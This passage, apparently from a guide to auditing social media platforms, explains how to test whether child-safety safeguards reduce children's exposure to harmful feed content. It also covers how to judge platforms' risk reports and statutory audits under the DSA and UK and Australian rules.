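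This test works less well for children, who may choose the feed that keeps them up until two in the morning, so for them the auditor should look at what the extra time replaces. Twenty more minutes after midnight on a school night cut into a child's sleep, but may do no harm on a Saturday afternoon. A feature trial with minors should therefore make night use a main outcome, alongside exposure to harmful content, and report total minutes without assuming that fewer is always better.

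## Testing whether safeguards reduce exposure

Platforms often respond to evidence of harm by announcing a safeguard, such as a teen account, a content filter or a reminder to take a break. An auditor should ask whether the safeguard exists and works as described, then whether children use it, and then whether it changes what the feed shows them. This order saves effort, because a safeguard that does nothing can't reduce exposure. But even a safeguard that works as described and is widely used can leave the feed mostly unchanged.

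### Does it exist and work as described?

The auditor starts by listing the safety features the platform says it offers. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (Ma, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) examined 352 company posts about such features from 2019 to 2024. These posts are announcements, so the auditor has to check which features still exist. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found that Meta's public list of 53 Instagram safety features included some that Meta had discontinued.

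Matsumoto, Béjar and colleagues (2026) tested 86 child-safety features on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube for *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. The Heat Initiative, a child advocacy group, supported the work, which ran from December 2025 to June 2026, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* The researchers set up accounts registered to minors and to adults and, according to Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims*, tried three scenarios: a child using the app normally, a teenager trying to get around a safeguard, and an adult trying to reach a child.

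A feature passed only if it did what the company claimed and a child could realistically find and use it. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* gives the results:

| Result | Meaning | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Worked, and a child could use it | 35 |
| Broken | Failed at its purpose, or was trivial to get around | 22 |
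| Broken and buried | Failed, and was also hard to reach | 12 |
| Buried | Worked, but was too hard to find or set up | 8 |
| Missing | The researchers could not trigger it | 9 |

*More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* (Duffy, 2026) reports failure rates of 73% for Snapchat, 66% for Instagram, 55% for YouTube and 50% for TikTok. These rates imply 8, 19, 12 and 12 failures respectively, which add up to the total of 51. A chart on Northeastern University's page gives 20 for Instagram and 10 for YouTube, which would make the total 50. Neither set of figures ranks the platforms by safety, because a default that protects every child counts the same as a prompt that hardly anyone sees.

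Some apps suggested harmful searches to children's accounts. When the researchers used a minor's TikTok account to look up eating disorders and self-harm, the app then suggested searching for "how to pretend to eat your food". When a child account began typing "eating disorder" on Instagram, the app offered misspellings that could get past its own restrictions. On Snapchat, an adult account could find and message a child account. None of the tools against bullying passed, and only about a third of those against compulsive use did. Most of the safeguards that passed worked by default. For example, Instagram makes new teenage accounts private, and TikTok puts under-13s into a view-only service without search or messaging.

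The companies disputed the findings. Meta said that its prompt to reconsider a hurtful comment, which the researchers had rated as missing, isn't meant to appear when the commenter and the recipient follow each other. It also said that warning screens may not have appeared because the test feeds contained nothing sensitive. These are fair objections to the "missing" rating, and an auditor should confirm that the conditions for a safeguard were met before recording a failure. But a prompt that doesn't appear between people who follow each other would miss much of the bullying between classmates.

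Snap said many findings came from deliberate attempts to bypass protections, which typical users don't make. That defence is weaker for safeguards meant to stop determined adults. TikTok said an internal review had confirmed that its features worked as intended. Engadget notes that the New York Times reported replicating the study's findings.

Auditors also need to record whether a safeguard works as intended separately from whether it prevents harm. Instagram stopped adults from starting conversations with children who didn't follow them, as Meta had promised, but a child could still message an adult stranger, who could then reply freely. The researchers considered the protection compromised, while Meta said a child who sends a message wants to connect, and both descriptions of the feature are accurate.

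In 2025, Fairplay rated 47 Instagram tools on a stricter scale. Thirty were red, meaning they no longer existed or a tester could defeat them in under three minutes. Nine were yellow and eight (17%) were green. A tool that reduced harm without preventing it could only be yellow, so a filter that halved the number of self-harm videos would not have been green. In 2026, 34% of Instagram features passed, but the lists and criteria differ, so the higher figure isn't evidence of improvement. The two tests also aren't fully independent, since Béjar worked on both.

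Neither scorecard measures exposure. Fairplay says explicitly that its report does not estimate how often Instagram's feeds show teenagers harmful content.

### Do children use it?

A safeguard's overall effect depends on how many children it covers. Suppose a button cuts harmful videos by 80% for those who use it, but only 5% of children do. If those children would otherwise see as many harmful videos as other children, total exposure falls by 4%. A default filter that cuts harmful videos by only 20% but covers 90% of children reduces the total by 18%.

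Some safeguards, such as reporting tools, may help very few users. Fairplay cites Meta's estimates that fewer than 1% of users report harmful experiences and that 2% of those who report get help. On those figures, at most two in every 10,000 people with a harmful experience would get help by reporting it. *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change*, a summary of research from the London School of Economics, reports that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have moved away from protective defaults towards tools such as parental controls. This shift makes it more important to measure how many people use the tools.

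In its reply to the 86-feature test, YouTube said that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed that the tools gave them confidence. The figure excludes parents who never used the accounts, and it measures parents' confidence rather than what their children see. An auditor should ask the platform what share of children's accounts have each safeguard on at sign-up, after a month and after a year, and how many children switched it off.

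### Comparing accounts before and after

To find out whether a safeguard changes the feed, the auditor needs treated and control accounts. All the accounts first behave in the same way until their feeds contain a steady share of the content in question. The auditor records, say, 200 videos from each account, then applies the safeguard to a random half of the accounts. Both groups keep behaving in the same way, and the auditor records another 200 videos from each account at the same time.

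Suppose harmful videos fall from 12% to 6% of the feed in the treated accounts and from 12% to 9% in the controls:

effect = (6 − 12) − (9 − 12) = −3 percentage points

This is the same subtraction as for drift. The treated accounts improved by 6 points, but the controls improved by 3 without the safeguard, so the safeguard accounts for the other 3. The treated accounts saw a third less harmful content than the 9% they would probably have seen without it.

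The safeguard needs to be assigned to accounts at random. If the auditor gave it to the accounts with the worst feeds, some of those feeds would improve by chance, since an unusually bad day is usually followed by a more ordinary one. The test also needs enough accounts. If the change varies between accounts with a standard deviation of 5 points, 30 accounts per group give a margin of error of about 2.6 points, just small enough to distinguish the 3-point effect from zero. Ten accounts per group give a margin of about 4.7 points, which is too large to rule out that the safeguard had no effect.

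The protocol needs adjusting for each safeguard:

| Safeguard | Treated accounts | Control accounts | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" button | Watch matching videos, then mark them | Watch matching videos for as long, without marking them | Time spent finding the button may count as interest |
| Feed reset | Reset once, then behave as before | Behave as before without a reset | The feed may be no cleaner than a new user's |
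| Keyword filter | Block a fixed list of words | Block nothing | Misspellings, and videos with no caption |
| Teen account | Register as 17 | Register as 18 | Age may change the feed in other ways |
| Restricted mode, which hides mature videos | Switch it on | Leave it off | It may hide useful videos too |

Teen accounts are harder to test because their protections apply from sign-up, leaving no earlier period for comparison. The auditor can instead randomly assign an age of 17 or 18 to otherwise identical new accounts and compare their feeds. A change to the rules also allows a before-and-after comparison. *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Instagram announced it would base its teen accounts on the PG-13 film rating. An auditor already running accounts of both ages could have measured how the difference between their feeds changed.

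Meta says that teenagers with teen accounts see less sensitive content, but its published reply to the 86-feature test included no figures. The comparison of Instagram accounts registered as aged 13 and 18 found that the younger accounts were shown more harmful videos, but it had only two accounts per group. People outside the company therefore still cannot tell whether teen accounts reduce exposure, or by how much.

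Surveys can also lack a control. Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) reports that in late 2025, 73% of British 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, about the same as before new child-safety duties took effect that July. This is disappointing, but exposure might have risen without the duties. The survey also measured only whether children saw any harmful content, so it could miss a large fall in the amount they saw.

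### The "not interested" button

Kaplan and colleagues came close to the full protocol in their study of TikTok. In one experiment, they trained an account to watch cooking videos and made six copies of it. Two copies kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched them and then marked them "Not Interested". Each then went through 200 videos:

| Behaviour | Cooking videos in the feed |
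|---|---|
| Kept watching | 30.5% |
| Skipped | 16% |
| Watched, then marked "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Marking the videos cut their share of the feed by 84% compared with only watching them, to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from that of an unpersonalised feed. The fall was 26 percentage points when measured against the control copies, but it would have looked like about 40 if the researchers had compared the marked accounts with a training run in which cooking made up 44.5% of the feed.

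The researchers repeated the comparison in 15 runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting. Marking worked better than skipping in ten runs, and there was no clear difference between them in the other five. The researchers did not adjust their statistical test for clustering within accounts, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one for cooking.

The button is much less convincing as protection for a child. It is hidden in the Share menu or behind a long press, and children can use it only after they have seen the video and decided they don't want it. A girl drawn to extreme-diet videos may never press it. The experiment also measured whole topics, so it doesn't show whether the button can remove harmful diet advice without removing ordinary recipes.

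### Downranking and replacing videos on YouTube

Software on the user's device could change the feed without a child having to press anything. Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak (2026), in *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, simulated this on YouTube. Automated browsers first watched 30 seconds of each of about 100 videos, of which none, a quarter or half were harmful. They then went through 30 rounds of recommendations.

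In each round, a model read the titles and descriptions of the recommended videos and estimated how likely each was to involve physical harm, sexual content or hate. For one group of simulated users, the software moved the videos most likely to be harmful to the bottom of the list (downranking). For another, it replaced harmful videos with random harmless ones. A control group kept the original list. Each simulated user then chose a video, usually from near the top, and YouTube used that choice in making its next recommendations. The researchers tested the homepage and the "Up Next" list separately, which made 18 conditions with 1,000 simulated users in each.

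The researchers counted harmful videos in YouTube's original list, before the software altered it. The study therefore tests whether steering a user's choices leads YouTube to recommend fewer harmful videos. After 30 rounds, 4.16% of recommendations were harmful with either method, compared with 4.70% with neither, a relative fall of about 11%. The effect was clearer on the homepage. The table shows the change in the harmful share between the first and last rounds, in percentage points. The replacement column is calculated from the reported gaps between the two methods.

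| Harmful share of earlier viewing | No change to the list | Replacement | Downranking | Effect of downranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.5 | +2.2 | +0.8 | −1.7 |
| 25% | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| 50% | −1.7 | −2.2 | −3.1 | −1.4 |

The last column shows the change after subtracting the control group's change, as in the 12% example. In the bottom row, downranking's effect would have appeared to be 3.1 points from a before-and-after comparison alone, more than twice its actual effect.

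In Up Next, where under 1% of recommendations were harmful to begin with, neither method significantly changed that share between the first and last rounds. Downranking lowered the share over all 30 rounds combined, for example from 1.06% to 0.80% for users whose viewing was one-quarter harmful. Neither method had a significant effect on any single type of harm, so a parent worried about sexual videos couldn't rely on the overall reduction.

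Li and colleagues conclude that downranking works better than replacement, and suggest that random substitutes confuse the recommender. That is plausible, but it concerns the effect on YouTube's own recommendations. Replacement removes every flagged video from the list the user sees, while downranking only moves them lower. For a child who scrolls to the bottom, replacement could be the better protection even if YouTube's recommendations improve less.

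The simulated users also chose videos by position alone. A real child who looked for the harmful videos further down would lead YouTube to recommend more of them. The browsers weren't signed in, so YouTube had no stated age to act on. The same model both moved the harmful videos down and counted them, so any it missed stayed in place and weren't counted.

### Blocking too much

A filter can also remove helpful videos. Auditors call this overblocking, and they can't detect it from an exposure rate alone. Suppose 1,000 videos in a girl's feed include 60 that promote extreme dieting and 40 that support recovery from an eating disorder. She blocks the words "anorexia" and "eating disorder". The filter removes 20 of the harmful videos and 30 of the supportive ones, and unrelated videos replace them. The harmful share falls from 6% to 4%, and the supportive share from 4% to 1%.

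This could easily happen, because people who discuss recovery have good reason to use the correct medical terms, while communities that promote eating disorders use misspellings to avoid filters. A model that uses only titles and descriptions, like the one in the YouTube study, may also have trouble distinguishing videos that warn against harmful behaviour from videos that encourage it. Its 93.9% accuracy on test videos doesn't measure how often it would suppress a helpline's video.

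The auditor should therefore label supportive videos as well as harmful ones and report both shares. The auditor can also list some suitable videos in advance, on subjects such as sexual health, depression and recovery, and count how many an account can still find with the safeguard on. The scoring schemes for the 47 Instagram tools and the 86 features have no category for overblocking. TikTok's service for under-13s passed partly because it has no search function, which also prevents children from searching for help there.

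How much overblocking is acceptable depends on the harm. Losing some harmless videos is acceptable if it keeps suicide instructions away from children, but hiding most advice about puberty to remove a few suggestive jokes is harder to justify.

### When the harm comes back

A safeguard may work on the first day and fail by the second week. New slang gets past a keyword filter, and after a feed is reset, the system starts learning again from the same pauses in scrolling. The auditor should record the feeds of both groups again after, for example, 7, 14 and 28 days, and report each result separately. Averaging the results would hide the fact that an effect of 6 points on the first day had disappeared by the fourteenth.

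In the last phase of their experiment, Kaplan and colleagues had some accounts start watching the rejected topic again while matching accounts continued to reject it. The accounts that resumed watching saw significantly more of the topic than their matches in 11 of 15 runs if they had rejected it by skipping, and in 5 of 15 if they had rejected it by marking. A child who watches the topic again out of curiosity could therefore undo much of the improvement in their feed, though marking gives more lasting protection than skipping.

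The experiment doesn't show whether a topic comes back by itself. To test that, an auditor would need another group that stops using the button but treats the topic like any other. Each phase also lasted only 200 videos, which the British teenagers who donated their histories would typically watch in well under a day. Li and colleagues kept their software running for all 30 rounds, so their results don't show what happens after someone switches it off.

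Platforms also change their safeguards. In March 2025, Fairplay's testers could send messages from an adult account to a teenager who didn't follow it, but Meta appears to have fixed this later. Every test result should therefore include the test date and the app version.

### Children registered as adults

Most safeguards for children depend on the platform knowing who is a child. Ofcom found that in the previous month 84% of British 8- to 12-year-olds had used at least one of five large services with a minimum age of 13, although some may have used YouTube legitimately through a supervised account. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, but *Most social media child safety features fail* (2026), a news report, cites several studies suggesting that many still get onto the platforms.

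Suppose teen accounts have an exposure rate of 4% and adult accounts 10%. An audit that registers every test account as a teenager would show that the safeguard reduces exposure by 6 percentage points. But if 40% of children have adult accounts, their average exposure is 6.4%, so the safeguard reduces it by only 3.6 points. A figure of 40% is plausible, since three of the seven British teenagers who donated their TikTok histories had accounts with adult ages.

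The auditor should therefore run some accounts that are registered as adults but behave like children, and record whether and when the platform moves them to teenage settings or asks for proof of age. The auditor should also test sign-up separately. According to Duffy, TikTok stops a child who has entered an age under 13 from trying again with an older birthdate on the same device. This is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't stop a child who lies the first time.

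Laura Edelson, one of the researchers behind the 86-feature test, considers it important for children's accounts to state the child's real age, even though the protections are not fully effective (Children and Screens' *Do Social Media Child Safety and Content Moderation Features Work?*). Parents can act on that advice immediately, but a platform should not assume that they have followed it when estimating how many children its safeguards protect.

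## Judging a platform's risk assessment and its statutory audit

A platform can test a safeguard on millions of users, while outside auditors have to test it with a few dozen accounts. The DSA is meant to put that advantage to public use by requiring very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the risks of their services, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. Anyone reviewing these documents should check whether the platform measured a risk or only described it.

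### What the DSA requires

Five articles matter most for children's feeds:

| Article | Duty | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security, and show them no advertising based on profiling | Do the settings protect children who never change them? |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, including those that come from the recommender system | Did the platform measure what its feed shows children? |
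| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | How much did each measure reduce exposure? |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit | What did the auditors test themselves? |
| 40 | Give regulators and qualifying researchers access to data | Can anyone outside the company check the answers? |

Article 28 also applies to most smaller platforms that minors can use.

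Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access. They can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data, such as a video's view count. For non-public data, such as which videos the feed showed to 13-year-olds, they need approval from the regulator in the platform's EU home country, which for TikTok is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. This second route opened on 29 October 2025. That month, the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to public data. *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), a Bot Mutiny news report published a year later, mentions no final decision. An auditor who plans a study around Article 40 should have another source of data ready, such as donated histories.

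### The Commission's case against TikTok

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. These are accusations that the company can answer before the Commission decides.

In its February findings on addictive design, the European Commission said that TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. It considered TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss and said its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender system. Its evidence included TikTok's risk reports, internal data, answers to formal questions, published research and interviews with experts.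 An EU official quoted by RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, said investigators had found serious shortcomings in several of the risk reports.

The complaint about missing indicators is easier to verify than the claim that the design harms children, since no published trial seems to have isolated the effect of infinite scroll on a commercial feed. TikTok also appears to have had the data. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared the company's EU risk reports with internal documents from American lawsuits. According to one expert report for the plaintiffs, TikTok's own studies found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. It isn't clear whether this means on a given night or at least once in a month. Either way, TikTok could have reported night use by age. A TikTok spokesperson called the February findings "categorically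 false and entirely meritless", according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU wants to label addictive design a systemic risk*.

The European Commission's July preliminary findings concerned who can see children's videos on TikTok (*Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). If a minor makes an account public, even people without a TikTok account may be able to watch. TikTok can also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. The Commission wants minors' public accounts to be visible by default only to users the minor has accepted. It also wants TikTok to keep minors' videos out of the For You feed and away from audiences outside the platform. An auditor can check much of this without statistics, by viewing a test account registered to a 16-year-old from a browser that isn't logged in. TikTok said its teen accounts already had more than 50 privacy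 and safety features (Tar, 2026, *TikTok faces EU preliminary findings over minors' account settings*), but the number of features doesn't answer a complaint about this setting.

In November the Commission turned to TikTok's ranking and found that the company had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk of rabbit holes about subjects such as sadness and body image. Investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" clips, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that they obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and examined some 20,000 videos. Psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists helped them interpret the evidence. One official said the investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm.

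Outsiders can't yet judge how strong this evidence is, because officials keep the testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. The 20,000 videos could come from 40 accounts that each saw 500 or from four that each saw 5,000, and four accounts would provide much weaker evidence. The Commission also said that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The button worked well in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, which tested it over only 200 videos. It may work at first and then fail, particularly for a child who marks some videos and lingers on others.

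The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Ignoring viewing time would stop a distressed child's pauses from counting as interest. It could also stop a child from seeing less of a topic by scrolling past it, the way Kaplan and colleagues' accounts did. TikTok could try the change on a random group of users first and compare how much repetition they and other users see.

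TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. All three sets of findings were still preliminary in November 2026.

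### Reading TikTok's 2025 risk report

TikTok itself acknowledges in its 2025 risk report that repeatedly viewing what it calls "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even when every video follows the rules. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the company then assessed this risk.

TikTok gives a single rating to "Online Engagement Risks", a category that includes extended use, Concentrated Content and social comparison, for minors and adults alike. It rates the inherent risk, before any safeguards, as Medium-High and the residual risk, after safeguards, as Medium. If its safeguards cut extended use substantially but did nothing about Concentrated Content, the rating for the whole category could still fall from Medium-High to Medium, and readers couldn't tell that one of the risks was unchanged. The rating could also fall if the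 risk decreased for adults but not for 13-year-olds.

TikTok's main safeguard against rabbit holes is dispersion, which avoids recommending a series of similar videos on themes that could become a problem if repeated. Isola points out that TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it allows, only that it adjusts its "risk tolerance" as new information arrives. Without a stated limit, nobody can say whether dispersion has failed when a user is shown eight videos about loneliness in a row, because TikTok may have intended to allow that.

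As evidence for the Medium rating, TikTok reports that between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 it removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges, all after users had reported them. But dispersion works on videos that TikTok allows. If a girl's feed contains 60 permitted videos about sadness a day, it will still contain 60 whether TikTok removes 20,000 other videos or 200,000. The counts are hard to interpret even as evidence about moderation, because a rise could mean that TikTok found a larger share of the harmful videos or that people uploaded more of them. And because these removals followed user reports, somebody had already seen each video.

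Meta's risk reports contain a figure that is similarly easy to misread. Chapman and Steinberg quote Meta's statement that Facebook removed 6.8 million items under its suicide, self-injury and eating disorder rules in the first quarter of 2025, and found 98.9% of them proactively. The percentage covers only items that Facebook removed, so it would be the same if another 10 million such items had stayed up unnoticed.

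TikTok measures its user tools by how many people adopt them. It reports that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered keywords or hashtags as of March 2025. TikTok has about 170 million users in the EU (McNeil, 2026, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*), so about 1.5% of them had used the filter. If these users were typical and the filter removed every harmful video from their feeds, total exposure to harmful videos would fall by about 1.5%. The effect could be larger if the most exposed children were more likely to use the filter, or close to zero if most of its users were adults avoiding television spoilers.

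TikTok also publishes little about how many of its users are children. According to McNeil, the Commission estimates that most of the 170 million users are children, but that can't be right, because the EU has only about 80 million people under 18.

The American court documents suggest that TikTok could have reported much more. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 77% to 91% of users had daily screen-time reminders on, which was the default setting, but only about 1.5% used screen-time breaks and at most 1.8% used sleep reminders. A high adoption rate also doesn't show that a tool works. In an internal study of the "take a break" videos, 91% of users watched less than five seconds.

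In one TikTok A/B test, screen-time tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 on weekends, according to an expert for the plaintiffs. That is far more than the 1.5 minutes a day in the test described in the Kentucky complaint, so the two tests probably covered different tools or users. TikTok's leadership had also decided to accept a fall of at most 5% in time spent by minors and excessive users. For a teenager who uses the app for 242 minutes a day, the threshold for the heaviest-using tenth, 5% is about 12 minutes. A platform that calls a safeguard effective should disclose any such limit, because it may have rejected a more effective version that exceeded it.

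Figures from lawsuits need the same scrutiny as figures from platforms, and some can't mean what they appear to. Chapman and Steinberg report that 13% of TikTok's American minors, nearly 9 million, used it for more than 3.5 hours a day. That implies about 69 million minors on the app, which is nearly the number of children of all ages in the country. They also presume that 10 million people who spent more than six hours a day on TikTok were American minors. But TikTok described six hours as the 99th percentile, so 10 million people would be 1% of about a billion users.

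The most useful evidence on dispersion may come from a control group. Martin, citing a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, describes one made up of about 10% of users, from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case doesn't show whether the changes would have helped him, but if TikTok assigned users to the group at random, it could calculate how much the changes reduced repetition in general. A reviewer should ask for that result and ask how long TikTok kept children in the group after it had reason to think the changes helped.

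Vague reports have a reasonable defence, since a company that measures more gives the regulator more to use against it. The law firm Slaughter and May argues that Articles 34 and 35 rely on self-incrimination, because a platform has to explain why it is dangerous and then wait for the Commission to decide whether it has done enough. The firm would expect the law or official guidance to define the risks clearly. These objections support clear standards more than they justify leaving out results the company already has. The Commission could weaken the incentive to measure less by treating a missing measurement as seriously as a bad one.

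TikTok's 2025 report is no longer the latest, because platforms published their 2026 risk assessments and audits towards the end of the year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library of these documents, with an AI assistant that can search them and cite the page. This makes it easier to check whether a rating changed from one year to the next and whether the evidence for it changed too, though the reviewer should still open each cited page.

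### What the statutory auditors checked

The yearly audit under Article 37 should catch weak evidence. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines how auditors worked in the first round. The researchers, from the Kempelen Institute (KInIT), analysed the public reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok for August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three, and KPMG audited TikTok.

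The analysis covers the rules on users' control over recommendations, advertising to minors based on profiling, and advertising based on sensitive data. It leaves out how the auditors judged compliance with Articles 34 and 35, so it can't show whether anyone properly checked the platforms' risk assessments.

| Platform | Control over recommendations | Advertising and minors |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Said YouTube separated minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure |
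| Facebook and Instagram | Checked that users could find and change the option | Accepted the user's stated age; Meta showed no adverts to users it identified as minors |
| TikTok | Could not confirm that the options worked throughout the period | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because of the Commission's proceedings |

For sensitive data, the auditors looked at the categories YouTube offers advertisers, Meta's contracts with advertisers, and TikTok's blocking of forbidden keywords. None of these checks would reveal whether a system had learned from users' clicks to show dieting adverts to girls with eating disorders.

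The auditors followed an international standard that grew out of financial auditing. They inspected documents and settings, watched procedures, questioned staff, sought confirmation from third parties and repeated some procedures themselves. These methods can establish that a button exists, but they are much less suited to showing how it affects a feed that keeps adapting. EY came closest to showing such an effect with its before-and-after comparison on YouTube, but the published description includes no measure of how much the recommendations changed. Without a matched account that kept the old setting, some of the change could also have been ordinary variation.

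A phrase such as "reasonable accuracy" can hide a serious failure. Suppose 2 million of a platform's 10 million accounts belong to minors, and its age model classifies every adult correctly but classifies 500,000 of the minors as adults. The model is 95% accurate, yet a quarter of the minors get adult settings.

Auditors can also make mistakes by trusting what a platform tells its users. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok provides explanations would have passed the platform.

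The researchers also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they could not test something, while other platforms received positive ones on thin evidence. If this is a general pattern, it rewards auditors for saying less. But three of the four reports came from one firm, so the difference may only reflect how EY and KPMG write. They saw only the public versions of the reports, and confidential annexes may contain more technical detail. Two more rounds of audit reports have appeared since, so methods may have improved.

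The researchers propose adding tests with simulated users, which is the institute's own line of work. The proposal is still sensible, since independent test accounts have found things that a review of documents would miss. But such tests would not solve the problem that the platform chooses and pays its own auditor. The researchers mention rotating the firms or using state-funded auditors as neglected alternatives.

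### The UK, Australia and proposed EU rules

The UK's Online Safety Act is more specific about children than the DSA. Services that children are likely to use must consider different age groups separately and take account of their algorithms and features, such as autoplay, that affect how much children use the service. The main child-safety duties have applied since July 2025. The Act does not require a yearly independent audit, as the DSA does, but Ofcom can demand information, commission an expert report and impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

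Australia relies on several narrower schemes. The government expects services to take reasonable steps to make their recommender systems safe, for example by offering an opt-out, and the eSafety Commissioner can require platforms to report on those steps and can publish the results. Enforceable industry codes cover illegal and age-restricted material, and platforms also have a duty to keep under-16s from having accounts. In May 2026 a broader duty of care was still only a government commitment, so a reviewer in Australia depends heavily on what the regulator chooses to ask.

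Two EU proposals would regulate design more directly. The Digital Fairness Act, which Isola described as forthcoming in November 2026, may require companies to give consumers effective controls for turning off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. TikTok's adoption figures suggest that optional controls would protect few children unless these features were off by default. The KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Because of the word "solely", a platform might try to comply by adding one minor signal, such as an occasional survey answer, and leaving the rest of its formula unchanged.

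### What a reviewer should demand

Under any of these laws, a platform can support a claim about a safeguard with the same kinds of evidence. If TikTok says that dispersion protects teenagers from rabbit holes, a reviewer should ask for:

1. The quantity that dispersion is meant to change and the limit it has to meet, such as no more than ten videos about sadness or body image in any 100.
2. The same figure for comparable users without dispersion, over the same dates.
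3. The number of users in the sample, how TikTok chose them, which countries and languages they came from, and how many videos each one saw.
4. The share of relevant videos that TikTok's labelling model misses and the share of unrelated ones it wrongly flags, both checked against human labels, with a margin of error for the final result.
5. Separate results for ages 13 to 15 and 16 to 17, including the most exposed 1% of each group, and an estimate for children whose accounts are registered to adults.
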